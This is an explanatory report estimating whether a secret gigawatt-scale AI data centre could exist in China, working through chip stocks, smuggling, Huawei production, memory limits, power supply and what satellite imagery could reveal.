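# Locating a hidden gigawatt-scale AI data centre in China

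## What a hidden gigawatt AI site would be and why people look for one

An AI data centre is one or more buildings full of specialised chips that train and run AI models. The largest now draw as much electricity as a sizeable city. A hidden one in China would be a site on that scale whose existence, purpose or true size outsiders do not know. Nobody has publicly shown that one exists, but governments and researchers still have reasons to look. Whether they could find such a site, or rule it out, depends largely on chips, power lines, waste heat, and buildings big enough to see from orbit.

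### The parts of the site

Training a large model spreads one long calculation across thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. Engineers therefore pack the chips close together in cabinet-sized racks of servers and join the racks with a fast internal network. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, by the research institute Epoch AI, describes a standard Nvidia rack that holds 72 chips, stands a little over two metres tall and draws more than 100 kilowatts. A rack in an ordinary data centre draws about 10 kilowatts.

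Nearly all of that electricity becomes heat. Liquid flowing through metal plates on the chips absorbs this heat and transfers it to water, which carries it outdoors. There, air-cooled chillers (refrigeration units with fans) or cooling towers, which evaporate water, release the heat into the air. Grid power arrives through a substation, which lowers the high voltage for local use. Diesel generators provide backup power during outages, and the plans for one American site include 238 of them.

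Most of the equipment that serves an AI data centre's chips is visible from above, though the chips themselves are not. Epoch AI's *Methodology* distinguishes an AI data centre from a warehouse or a factory by its combination of cooling units, backup generators and a substation. In China, the substation is often inside a plain rectangular building, with only the cables visible.

Power is the usual measure of such a site, and there are two ways to count it. *IT power* is the electricity that the servers and network equipment use. *Total facility power* is everything the site draws, cooling and other overheads included. The ratio between the two capacities is the *peak PUE* (PUE stands for power usage effectiveness):

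$$\text{total facility power} = \text{IT power} \times \text{peak PUE}$$

Where it has no better evidence, Epoch assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else. The PUE that companies publish is an average over time, which tends to be slightly lower than the peak because cooling uses the most power on hot days.

Computing capacity needs a separate unit, because chips differ so much. An *H100-equivalent* is the peak speed of one Nvidia H100 chip at 8-bit arithmetic, the number format that Epoch believes most frontier training runs use:

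$$\text{H100-equivalents} = \frac{\text{number of chips} \times \text{peak 8-bit operations per second per chip}}{1.979 \times 10^{15}}$$

A chip half as fast as an H100 counts as half of one.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 170 MW of IT power and 81,000 H100-equivalents, all from Huawei's own Ascend chips. Epoch's default ratios of total site power to IT power are 1.2 and 1.4. Either could plausibly apply to Huawei, so the whole site would draw between 204 MW and 238 MW.

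A site's power can be a poor guide to its computing capacity. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, Horinger has about 18% of the IT power of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, but just 7% of its computing capacity, so it needs roughly two and a half times as much electricity per unit of computing. A gigawatt of Huawei chips therefore provides much less computing for training than a gigawatt of recent Nvidia chips.

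### How big a gigawatt is

A gigawatt site draws one gigawatt of total facility power. At a peak PUE between 1.2 and 1.4, 714 to 833 MW of that goes to IT equipment. The AI chips themselves get less than half of the gigawatt, based on Epoch's standard allowance for other processors, memory, networking and losses.

A one-gigawatt site running at full power for a year (8,760 hours) would consume 8.76 terawatt-hours of electricity, compared with about 9 for Seattle. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) compares a gigawatt to the demand of around a million American homes.

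A one-gigawatt site would take less than a tenth of one percent of China's electricity supply. Epoch equates 30 GW with 2.5% of the country's average generation, which implies a national figure of about 1,200 GW. Divided evenly among the 31 provinces, regions and municipalities of mainland China, that is about 39 GW each, and the site would take about 2.6% of one share. Real provinces vary enormously around that average. A gigawatt is too small to notice in national statistics, so it makes more sense to look in those of individual counties, where it would be conspicuously large.

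It would also be large by the AI industry's standards. In Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the biggest operating site in November 2026 is Amazon's site for the AI company Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, with about 1,037 MW of IT power. Colossus 2 follows with 946 MW and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, with 824 MW. A Chinese gigawatt site would have about as much IT power as Abilene and four to five times as much as Horinger. Epoch expects these estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true values about 80% of the time.

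The word "site" is also imprecise. Epoch AI's *Data centers* counts buildings as one data centre if they are near each other (as a rule of thumb, less than 10 km apart) and share a hardware owner or an operator. The buildings may or may not be joined by a fast network. China has districts where many companies have data centres next to each other, and such a district could reach a gigawatt in total without containing a gigawatt site.

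### Four meanings of "hidden"

People use "hidden" for situations that call for quite different evidence.

The simplest kind of hidden site is one that no outsider knows about. Such sites are common, and usually nobody is trying to hide them. While looking for a Meta data centre, Epoch's researchers found Amazon and Microsoft data centres they had not known about in the same business park. They estimate that their database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity in December 2026, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%. When Globaïa's *The Build-out*, a visualisation of the data, described the database, only three of its 86 sites were Chinese, which Globaïa attributes to what open sources can verify. A site's absence from the database is therefore little evidence of secrecy. To find an unknown site, an observer works out where power, cooling and fibre would allow one, collects leads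 from documents and people, and searches satellite images of the places that remain.

A site may also be in plain view but mistaken for something else, such as a factory or a power station. Satellite images are the main tool for recognising such a site. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes infrared images as especially promising because the heat from so many chips is difficult to mask.

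A data centre can also be publicly acknowledged while its user or purpose stays secret. Images help very little in this case. Epoch often cannot tell who uses even the American sites it has measured, because AI companies rent capacity under confidential deals. A single facility can also split its chips among many jobs, and nothing on the roof shows whether they are training a model or running a chatbot. Procurement records, suppliers and staff are better sources.

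Lastly, a known site may be larger than its owner declares. An observer can check this roughly by counting the cooling equipment and estimating the power from it. If a company declared 700 MW of IT power but had installed 900 MW, the difference would fall within Epoch's usual error, whereas 800 MW installed at a site declared at 200 MW would stand out.

The number of chips in China matters in all four cases. It limits how many a hidden site could contain. If it were much larger than the number at known sites, that would suggest that something is missing, but it wouldn't show what or where.

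### Who looks, and why

Much of the published thinking about hidden AI sites comes from people planning for an international agreement on AI. States may refuse to limit their own AI development if they can't check that rivals are doing the same. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between confirming that declared uses of computing power follow the rules and confirming that there are no undeclared uses. The second task includes making sure nobody has a hidden AI data centre.

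Opinions differ on how much satellites can help. Wasil and colleagues list remote sensing among the methods a state can use without the other side's permission, along with whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence, but they concede that no single method is foolproof. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists, also treats imagery as one of several methods. Baker and colleagues rank satellite images lower, placing them with open-source information among the "less robust" supplements to six main layers of verification, one of which is national intelligence work. But they want a system that can catch a state using a few thousand chips and determined to hide it. A gigawatt site would be a far bigger target, so their ranking may be too pessimistic for this case.

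Intelligence assessment is a reason to look for a hidden site even without a treaty. An estimate of China's AI training capacity that missed a gigawatt site would be too low by some 340,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents, even if the site's chips were as power-hungry as Horinger's. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), written by Jacob Stokes for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommends that the United States develop a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, generally means AI that performs at human level across a wide variety of tasks.

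Export controls are another reason to look for such a site. The United States restricts the sale of its best AI chips to China, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington needs something like a know-your-customer scheme to enforce those rules and learn how buyers get around them. Enforcement officers care about restricted chips in a well-known data centre as much as in a secret one.

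The most contentious motive is contingency planning. Stokes also wants American officials to rehearse, in a simulated crisis, when and how they might intervene to keep China from reaching AGI. His options include missiles and bombs, which he calls the most dangerous in a passage quoted in TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, objected that strikes would risk a shooting war between two nuclear-armed countries, and that it would be reckless to attack data centres over how they might be used in the future. Uncertainty about future use also limits the search, because a satellite image can show that a building is a data centre but not what its owner intends to train there.

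### Whether to expect a secret site

Most of what outsiders can see of China's build-out is advertised. Reporters for CBS News' *While many Americans resist, China embraces AI data center boom* drove for miles between multistorey data centres under construction at Ulanqab, in Inner Mongolia, where as many as 30,000 workers have come to build. In the finished areas, the avenues are named after the AI companies. The Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, counted more than 250 AI data centres that China had built or announced by mid-2024, according to George Washington University's national security news site. These examples show that China does not normally build AI data centres in secret, though they do not rule out a secret site.

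The most concrete reason to hide a site is the chips inside it. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips where they can get them, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. Anyone who obtained restricted chips in bulk would have an obvious reason to hide where they are.

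Fear of attack could be another reason to hide a site. Global Times' *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, a reply to Stokes in the Chinese state press, called talk of such strikes indistinguishable from terrorism and noted that his ideas might become official policy. A government that believed they might would want its most important data centre to be hard to identify. The Chinese military also has some interest in AGI. A *PLA Daily translation* presents an essay on AGI and warfare by Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng, of China's National Defense University. This is weak evidence for a secret site, since officers can write about AGI whether or not China has a gigawatt-scale data centre to develop it.

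However, it isn't clear that China's leaders want AGI badly enough to build a secret gigawatt-scale data centre for it. Stokes himself finds that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but is not the "North Star" that it is in Silicon Valley, and may never be. Chips are also scarce, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* predicts that the shortage will get worse as demand grows. A secret site would leave fewer chips for commercial developers.

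Computing capacity is a national programme in China, with published targets, so a developer working within it has little to gain from hiding a building. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) cites a goal of 300 exaflops (300 billion billion operations per second) for 2025 under East Data, West Computing, the plan to place data centres in inland regions with cheap power. The developer also doesn't need to avoid local protest, which CBS News found to be almost absent.

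A site this large is hard to keep secret. About 3,000 people from several organisations were on site at Abilene in July 2025, and Epoch estimates that a gigawatt of facility power typically costs around $30 billion. Construction is cheaper in China, but someone could still notice the workers, suppliers and cooling equipment. For this reason, Epoch considers the common comparison with the Manhattan Project "somewhat inapt".

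The case against an unnoticed gigawatt campus looks stronger, because most motives for secrecy don't require one. A company with smuggled chips can put them in an ordinary data centre under another firm's name, and an army can rent space in a commercial building, so a search is more likely to find a hidden user at a known site. Hiding the building itself would make sense if a treaty capped the size of data centres or if China came to expect an attack on them, but so far the treaty is only a research proposal and the attack only a think tank's scenario.

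## How many chips the site would need

Chips are the scarcest part of a Chinese data centre. If China doesn't have enough to fill a gigawatt site, there is no full site to find. Filling one in secret with only just enough chips in the country would leave the rest of China's AI industry short of them.

On the public evidence, a one-gigawatt data centre reported in July 2026 has far more power capacity than its chips need. Chang (2026), in *Zhipu shares surge 37% as firm builds giant data centre*, linked the jump in the Chinese AI developer's share price to reports that it had completed the centre using only domestic chips. Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, had not disclosed the location. According to SBS's *중국 AI 기업 즈푸, 자국산 반도체로 데이터센터 완공*, a Korean summary of Bloomberg's reporting, the centre was partly running and held more than 10,000 chips. If they use as much power as the chips at Horinger, 10,000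 of them need about 17 MW, or 2% of what a gigawatt site can supply to its IT equipment. The true number of chips may be much higher, and Xataka's *La startup china de IA que lanzó el sorprendente modelo GLM-5.2* notes that nobody has said what share of the planned capacity those chips represent.

### From a gigawatt to a number of chips

At a peak PUE of 1.3, the middle of the usual range, a gigawatt of total facility power leaves about 770 MW of IT power:

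$$\frac{1{,}000\ \text{MW}}{1.3} \approx 769\ \text{MW}$$

Horinger is the best guide to what Huawei chips can do with that. At the ratio of computing to power that Epoch AI estimates there, partly from the cooling equipment visible from above, the gigawatt site would have

$$769\ \text{MW} \times \frac{81{,}000}{170\ \text{MW}} \approx 370{,}000\ \text{H100-equivalents}$$

The number of physical chips is higher, because each is slower than an H100. Horinger uses two models, the Ascend 910B and the newer 910C. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* describes a Huawei system of 384 910Cs that performs 300 petaflops (300 million billion operations per second) in 16-bit arithmetic. That is 781 teraflops per chip, against 989 for an H100, so a 910C counts as about 0.79 of an H100. (The comparison uses 16-bit speeds because the 910C does not natively support FP8, the 8-bit format in which Epoch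 rates the H100.) The site would need about 460,000 910Cs, or roughly half a million Ascends if some were the weaker 910B. That is about ten times the 50,000 domestic chips on which the Chinese company Meituan claims to have trained a model. The technical plausibility of Meituan's claim is worth checking, according to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*.

Estimating from the power draw of Huawei's equipment gives a similar answer without relying on Horinger. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* puts the 384-chip system at about 600 kW, and sets aside 48 MW of a 400 MW data centre for ordinary processors and storage. Scaled to a gigawatt, that allowance is 120 MW. The remaining 650 MW could run about 1,080 systems with 415,000 chips, equivalent to 330,000 H100s.

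The same 650 MW would run about 320,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, since a rack of 72 draws 145 kW. That is fewer chips than with the 910C, but SemiAnalysis rates each GB200 as about three times as fast, which brings the site to 760,000 H100-equivalents. The estimate rises to 940,000 H100-equivalents when scaled from Colossus 2, which gets about two and a half times as much computing from each megawatt as Horinger.

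| Chips in a one-gigawatt site | Basis | Number of chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910C | Horinger today | 460,000 | 370,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | Power draw of a 384-chip system | 415,000 | 330,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | Horinger's Building 6, due in 2028 | 430,000 | 220,000 |
| Nvidia H200 | Power draw of an 8-chip server | 490,000 | 490,000 |
| Nvidia GB200 | Power draw of a 72-chip rack | 320,000 | 760,000 |

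The gap between Huawei's and Nvidia's chips comes mostly from manufacturing. Nvidia's GB200 is three times as fast as Huawei's 910C but uses only a quarter more power, about 2 kW compared with about 1.6 kW, including each chip's share of the surrounding system. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, can print smaller transistors, which need less energy per operation. Epoch AI estimates that the best process in mass production at SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, packs transistors half as densely as the one TSMC uses for Nvidia's latest generation. US export controls keep the most advanced chip-printing machines out of China. Huawei compensates by joining more chips together, which takes extra networking equipment and more power.

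Huawei's newer chip, the Ascend 950, provides less computing power per watt than the 910C. It has two pieces of processing silicon of about 400 square millimetres each, where the 910C had two of about 665, probably because SMIC can make small pieces with fewer defects. The 950 is about half as fast as an H100. Horinger's Building 6, which Epoch expects to open in early 2028 with about 76,000 of the 950DT version, would add 135 MW of IT power but only 37,000 H100-equivalents. A gigawatt site full of 950DTs would therefore need nearly as many chips as one full of 910Cs and provide much less computing power. 370,000 H100-equivalents is a reasonable working number for a Huawei site built from the chips that China has now, but it could be quite wrong for one built later.

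### China's stock of chips

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) attributes 1.12 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to China. The numbers come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a dataset that estimates who owns the world's AI computing capacity. The paper writes "chips", but the unit is almost certainly H100-equivalents. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* gives a total in that unit for January 2026 that would fit with 20 million a few months later.

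Their Chinese figure probably leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) found evidence in indictments and investigative reporting that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents had reached China in breach of US export controls by the end of 2025. Epoch puts that at about a quarter of what China had bought legally or made itself, which implies a stock of about 1.2 million from those sources. Because much smuggling goes undetected, Epoch's median estimate of the smuggled total is higher, at 660,000, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. A year earlier, RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) said that even the highest smuggling estimates were typically tens of thousands of chips.

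Adding 660,000 to 1.12 million gives a stock of about 1.8 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, though uncertainty about smuggling alone means the total could be from 1.4 to 2.7 million. Epoch AI's newer *Geopolitics of AI* leads to a similar figure. It estimates that China has about 10% of all AI computing capacity since 2022, including the chips China makes itself, and 10% of 20.2 million is about 2 million.

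Some published totals are higher, but they count different things. ChinaTalk arrived at 2.7 million H100-equivalents by adding up supply and 2.8 million by estimating what China's AI workloads need. The supply figure includes Western cloud capacity that Chinese companies rent, and those chips are abroad, so they couldn't be installed at a site in China. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* gives a figure of 4.6 million accelerators in China by the end of 2025, but it counts all chips equally, regardless of speed. Half a million Ascends would be 11% of the CSIS count, while 370,000 H100-equivalents would be about 21% of a stock of 1.8 million. The second comparison is better because a training run needs computing speed, and old, slow chips add little.

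### Huawei's output and the memory shortage

According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's leading source of new AI computing power, at least on paper. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascends in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s.

The main limit on that output is high-bandwidth memory, or HBM: memory chips stacked on top of each other and placed right beside the processor. An AI chip spends much of its time waiting for data, and HBM delivers data much faster than ordinary memory. China's largest memory manufacturer, CXMT, is only beginning to make HBM in quantity. Huawei has relied on foreign HBM, much of it from a stockpile of about 13 million stacks that Chinese firms bought in late 2024, just before American controls took effect. Epoch expects that stockpile to run out in 2026.

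Its breakdown of Huawei's 2026 production shows how much depends on old or second-best memory:

| Chip | Memory | Number in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower, non-HBM memory | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled HBM, stretched by HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

The 950PR, which makes up half the total, is a chip for processing users' prompts, which can be done with slow memory. A training site would mostly use the other models, which total only about 500,000 H100-equivalents in 2026. One hidden gigawatt site would need nearly three quarters of them.

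Software is another obstacle. The Chinese developer DeepSeek could not complete a training run on Ascends, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Later Chinese models have done better, and Xataka reports that Z.AI trained its GLM-5.2 entirely on Ascends. Still, a developer free to choose would probably use Nvidia chips for a secret site. If they were H200s, which match the H100's peak speed, the site would need about 490,000, or three quarters of Epoch's median estimate for all chips smuggled through 2025. Gathering that many in one place would be hard, because smuggled chips reach China in small lots through many intermediaries. Epoch found a gap of more than $3 billion between China's recorded server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25 and Malaysia's recorded exports to China. At ChinaTalk's price of $450,000 for a server with eight H200s, $3 billion would buy about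 53,000 chips, a ninth of what the site needs.

### How big could a hidden site be?

Koopmanschap and Barten try to estimate the maximum size of any hidden site by counting the chips with no known owner. Of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch's data, 15.7 million belong to companies that Epoch can name. The other 4.5 million are China's 1.12 million and 3.36 million that belong to smaller companies or unknown buyers elsewhere. Koopmanschap and Barten assume that researchers could trace much of this remainder too, which leaves "on the order of a million" unaccounted for. They treat that million as a rough upper bound on the size of any hidden cluster in the world.

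Even at face value, the bound doesn't rule out a gigawatt site. A million H100-equivalents would fill a 2.7 GW site at Horinger's ratio, or one of just over 1 GW at Colossus 2's.

The bound is also uncertain. Epoch AI infers the largest owners' purchases from Nvidia's revenue disclosures, analysts' estimates and the companies' capital spending. A 5% error in the 15.7 million would change the remainder by almost 800,000, nearly as much as the bound. The top of Epoch's range for smuggling, 1.6 million, is higher than the bound. If that figure were right, some of the chips that Epoch assigns to owners outside China would actually be in China.

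Secret stockpiles are a less serious problem than they look, because the chips also need memory, which is in shorter supply. RAND reports that Huawei obtained about 3 million pieces of processor silicon from TSMC through a proxy company, enough for computing power equal to about a million H100s. The gigawatt site's 460,000 chips would take fewer than a third of those pieces, at two per chip. But each 910C carries 128 gigabytes of memory, or eight of the stockpiled stacks, and Epoch assumes that a fifth of chips fail in packaging, so the site would use about 4.6 million stacks. That is more than a third of all the stacks China stockpiled, and Epoch estimates that Huawei had enough left at the start of 2026 for only 280,000 more 910Cs. A secret stockpile could therefore supply the site only if Epoch is badly wrong about where the memory went.

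Memory supply similarly limits how much production could be under-reported. If CXMT and its smaller rival XMC secretly made twice as much HBM for Huawei in 2026 as Epoch thinks, the extra would supply 240,000 more 950DTs, a little over half of what a gigawatt site needs. Other Chinese chipmakers are a bigger gap in the data. The Decoder's list of the companies in Epoch's sales data includes Huawei but not Cambricon, which according to Xataka aims to make 500,000 accelerators in 2026. If each were as fast as an Ascend 950, they would add about 250,000 H100-equivalents. But Cambricon competes with Huawei for scarce Chinese memory, so it may well miss that target.

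Diversion weakens the bound the most. Epoch's dataset tracks who owns chips, not who uses them or where they are, so it would not show whether a Chinese company had put chips from a documented purchase in an undeclared building. The government could also tell several companies to pool their chips. Very few of the chips in China have a confirmed location, which is why staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat Epoch's count of verified Chinese systems as a lower bound. Moving chips out of known sites would be easier to notice, because filling one gigawatt site would take all the chips from four or five sites the size of Horinger, and the cooling equipment at those sites would fall idle.

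A million chips is therefore too low an upper limit for China. The only safe limit is the whole national stock, which could in principle fill about five one-gigawatt sites at Horinger's ratio. A single site is unlikely to use the whole stock, because that would leave every other Chinese developer without chips.

### The share that one site would take

At the end of 2025, a single hidden site with 370,000 H100-equivalents would have held about a fifth of the AI chips in China. Huawei's 2026 output raises the stock to about 2.7 million and lowers that share to 14%, even without counting other suppliers or further smuggling. The uncertainty about smuggling alone is more than three times the site's chip count, so an observer couldn't discover the site by adding up chips and noticing a shortfall, even though its share is large.

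The site's share will keep falling, although more slowly than Huawei's plans suggest. Once the stockpile of foreign HBM is gone, production will depend on how fast Chinese memory makers can expand. Epoch expects Huawei to reach only about 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028 if it has to rely on them for HBM. The site would take 42% of Huawei's output in 2026 and 37% in 2028. Huawei's output could dip in 2027. If it is between 0.3 and 0.9 million H100-equivalents that year, China's stock at the end of 2028 will be between 4 and 4.6 million, and one site will account for 8 or 9% of it.

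US export policy could ease this shortage sooner than Chinese chip production could. CFR calculates that exports of three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Filling a gigawatt site with H200s would take a sixth of those exports. A comparable gain through smuggled memory is much less plausible, because raising Huawei's 2028 output to 11 million H100-equivalents would require smuggling ten times its domestic memory supply, at a cost of more than $40 billion. Without such exports or smuggling, a secret gigawatt site remains a major national commitment until at least 2028, and whoever orders it will have to take chips from developers who already can't get enough.

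## Where a steady gigawatt of electricity can be had

A gigawatt site would need close to a gigawatt at almost every hour of the year, because whoever gathered half a million scarce chips would want them running day and night. It could be far from its users. Epoch AI calculates that a signal takes about 50 milliseconds to travel from Texas to Tokyo, while a model takes around ten seconds to write a long answer. Epoch concludes that power matters far more than distance in choosing where to build AI data centres.

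A data centre can tolerate short interruptions to its supply. Developers save copies of a model as they train it, so a power cut loses them time and money but not the whole run. Epoch also describes an arrangement in which data centres reduce their load when demand on the grid peaks, for 1 to 5% of the time (88 to 438 hours a year), in exchange for power they couldn't otherwise get. A dry-season shortage can last for months, much longer than this arrangement covers.

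### The grid connection

Large users usually connect to the grid at 220 or 500 kilovolts (kV). *建设项目环境影响报告表* (2025), an environmental filing by 远景（乌兰察布）科技开发有限公司, a subsidiary of the wind-turbine maker Envision, describes a 220 kV connection for an AI computing park at Ulanqab. The park's first phase would draw 160 MW. Envision planned a substation with two 160 MVA transformers, so that either could carry the whole phase if the other failed (for a data centre, a megavolt-ampere is nearly the same as a megawatt). Two power lines would run to a grid switching station and a third to a station that collects wind and solar power. The substation would cover 0.78 hectares, slightly more than a football pitch, and take six months to build.

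At the same ratio, a gigawatt site would need 13 transformers on about five hectares. With only one spare, five 250 MVA transformers would be enough. 化德县星远新能源科技有限公司, an energy company, chose that size for a battery station elsewhere in Ulanqab. Some designs are much more compact. 山西中云智谷数据科技有限责任公司's *建设项目环境影响报告表* (2026) allots 1,978 square metres to a 220 kV substation at a data-centre park in Datong, Shanxi, a quarter of the area of Envision's substation.

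The lines are harder to shrink. The switchgear at Envision's substation can handle 2,500 amperes, which limits each 220 kV line to

$$\sqrt{3} \times 220\ \text{kV} \times 2.5\ \text{kA} \approx 950\ \text{MVA}$$

and the wires themselves usually carry less. A gigawatt site would therefore need at least three such lines to keep running at full power after losing one. Two 500 kV lines would also do. In either case the site should be close to a 500 kV substation with power to spare, because every extra kilometre means more towers across open country. The battery station is 2.8 km from one.

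Batteries cover the first moments of a power cut until the diesel generators start, but diesel can't replace the grid for long. Generators burn roughly a quarter of a litre per kilowatt-hour, so supplying a gigawatt would take 250,000 litres an hour, or about 200 tanker loads a day.

### Hydropower in the south-west

Sichuan and Yunnan have some of the world's largest dams. Baihetan, on the border between them, has a capacity of 16 GW and a design output of about 62 TWh a year. That averages 7.1 GW, enough for seven sites of 1 GW each, although long-distance lines carry most of the electricity to the coast.

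But the two provinces' hydropower output varies with the season. Rain fills the rivers from about June to October, and in late winter output typically falls to around half of its summer peak or less. Yunnan has repeatedly ordered its aluminium smelters to cut production in the dry months, including in the winters of 2022–23 and 2023–24.

Hydropower can fall short even in the wet season. Sichuan gets about four fifths of its electricity from hydropower, and in August 2022 drought roughly halved what its dams could generate while a record heatwave drove up the use of air conditioning. The province ordered most of its industry to stop work for more than a week. A secret site with support from Beijing might have kept its power, because officials decide whose supply to cut first, but grid staff would know that one very large customer had stayed on.

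Guizhou is a safer choice because it has many coal plants as well as dams. The Straits Times' *China's AI ambitions hum in Guizhou's hills* also reports that the province has surplus renewable power, which data centres could absorb, and that China requires data centres to get 80% of their electricity from renewable sources by the end of the decade. That rule attracts declared data centres to Guizhou, but the owner of a secret one would have no reason to prove compliance.

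A dam is easy to see, but it feeds a shared grid, so an observer can't tell from the dam who uses its power. Only a dedicated line from the powerhouse to a large building would identify a customer.

The Yarlung Tsangpo project in Tibet would be far larger than any existing dam. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Yarlung Tsangpo Hydropower Fuels PRC's Energy-Computing Strategy*, its five stations would cost 1.2 trillion yuan ($168 billion) and could generate up to 300 TWh a year, an average of 34 GW. That stretch of river could support 60 to 80 GW of capacity.

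The Yarlung Tsangpo hydropower stations will not power a gigawatt site this decade. Premier Li Qiang launched construction in July 2025, and the project has no fixed deadline. The Three Gorges Dam first produced power in 2003, nine years after construction began, and at the same pace the Yarlung Tsangpo stations would start in 2034. Officials also intend most of the electricity for eastern provinces. Tibet opened its first AI computing centre in 2025 and is lobbying to become a national computing hub, but Jamestown notes the region's poor transport links and shortage of technicians.

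### Coal in Inner Mongolia and Xinjiang

Coal is the easiest source of a steady gigawatt. It generates over 60% of China's electricity, and Inner Mongolia and Xinjiang burn much of their coal close to the mines. Two standard 660 MW units running at about three quarters of full output would supply the site, and a third unit would cover for maintenance. Coal power depends much less on the season than hydropower does, although coal shortages contributed to power cuts across China in 2021.

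A new coal plant for the site would be conspicuous because it would have tall chimneys, large cooling structures, a coal yard, and a railway or conveyor to keep the yard full. South China Morning Post's *China spins up world's largest onshore wind-power facility in Inner Mongolia* equates 10 TWh of electricity with 2.96 million tonnes of standard coal. At that rate, a gigawatt site would need 2.6 million tonnes a year, or about 7,000 tonnes a day, roughly one long trainload.

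But the site may not need a new plant, because Chinese coal plants run at only about half their capacity on average. The Tuoketuo power station, near Huawei's data centre at Horinger, has a capacity of about 6.7 GW. If it raised its average output from 50% to 65% of capacity, it would produce an extra gigawatt without new construction at the plant. Existing coal plants are the hardest supply to trace. Satellite images might show more steam or a busier coal yard, but a cold winter in Beijing, which gets much of Tuoketuo's power, would cause the same changes.

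### Wind, sun and batteries

Envision's Galaxy campus at Ulanqab is the best public test of whether wind can power a large AI data centre. Envision (2026) announced its opening in August, and Enerdata's *Envision commissions 2 GW AI data centre in Inner Mongolia (China)* (2026) lists the first phase at 120 MW. Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus to rival US Stargate*, which draws on a SemiAnalysis site visit, reports that the wind farms have a combined capacity of 420 MW and that the first two phases are expected to draw 240 MW.

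Wind turbines rarely run at full power. Their capacity factor, which is average output as a share of maximum output, is 35 to 40% at Ulanqab. (Tom's Hardware prints the lower figure as "355", an obvious slip.) Two other wind farms in Inner Mongolia support this range. The one in the South China Morning Post's article has 3 GW of turbines and generates just over 10 TWh a year, or 38% of its maximum, and the figures in An, in *Trang trại điện gió trên đất liền lớn nhất Trung Quốc*, give 41% for a farm of 150 turbines. Galaxy's wind farms should therefore average

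$$420\ \text{MW} \times 0.35 = 147\ \text{MW} \quad \text{to} \quad 420\ \text{MW} \times 0.40 = 168\ \text{MW}$$

which is 61 to 70% of the 240 MW load.

Envision wants wind to provide more than 60% of the electricity for these two phases, and the calculated supply only just meets that target. In strong wind, the farms produce 180 MW more than the load, and this surplus counts towards the target only if batteries can store it. The 240 MW may also cover only the IT equipment, in which case the two phases would draw 288 to 336 MW in total and wind would provide 44 to 58% of their electricity.

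The grid has to supply the rest. Gerke's *China setzt auf grüne KI-Infrastruktur* describes the campus as largely independent of the public grid, but two of the three lines in the Envision subsidiary's filing run to the grid. The filing doesn't use the name Galaxy, but it probably describes the same campus, because 160 MW of total power for 120 MW of IT power gives a plausible ratio of 1.33.

A gigawatt site with Galaxy's mix would need just over four times as many turbines:

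| For a one-gigawatt site | Same wind share as Galaxy | Wind output equal to all annual use |
|---|---|---|
| Wind capacity | 1,750 MW | 2,500–2,860 MW |
| New turbines, 10 MW each | 175 | 250–286 |
| Older turbines, 4.3 MW each | 409 | 584–668 |

Envision is also adding four-hour batteries. At one gigawatt, four hours of storage is 4 GWh. DonanımHaber's *Çin'de 4 GWh kapasiteli dünyanın en büyük bataryalı enerji depolama tesisi* reports that Envision calls a plant of that capacity China's largest energy storage project. The battery station planned by 化德县星远新能源科技有限公司 would store half as much, in 400 battery containers with 100 power-conversion units, on 11.4 hectares. A gigawatt site would need two such stations, with 800 containers on 23 hectares.

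Four hours of storage can cover an evening lull in the wind but not a calm day. Running the site for 24 hours without wind would take 4,800 containers on about 137 hectares. *Envision Turns Wind Power Into AI Power in Northern China* (Lu, 2026) reports that Ulanqab had 11.1 GWh of storage in total at the end of 2025. That would run the site for 11 hours. Wind in northern China also tends to be weaker in summer, and batteries of this kind can't store power from one season to the next. A site that ran on wind and batteries alone would have to shut down often, so a wind-powered gigawatt site almost certainly has a grid connection or a large power station of its own.

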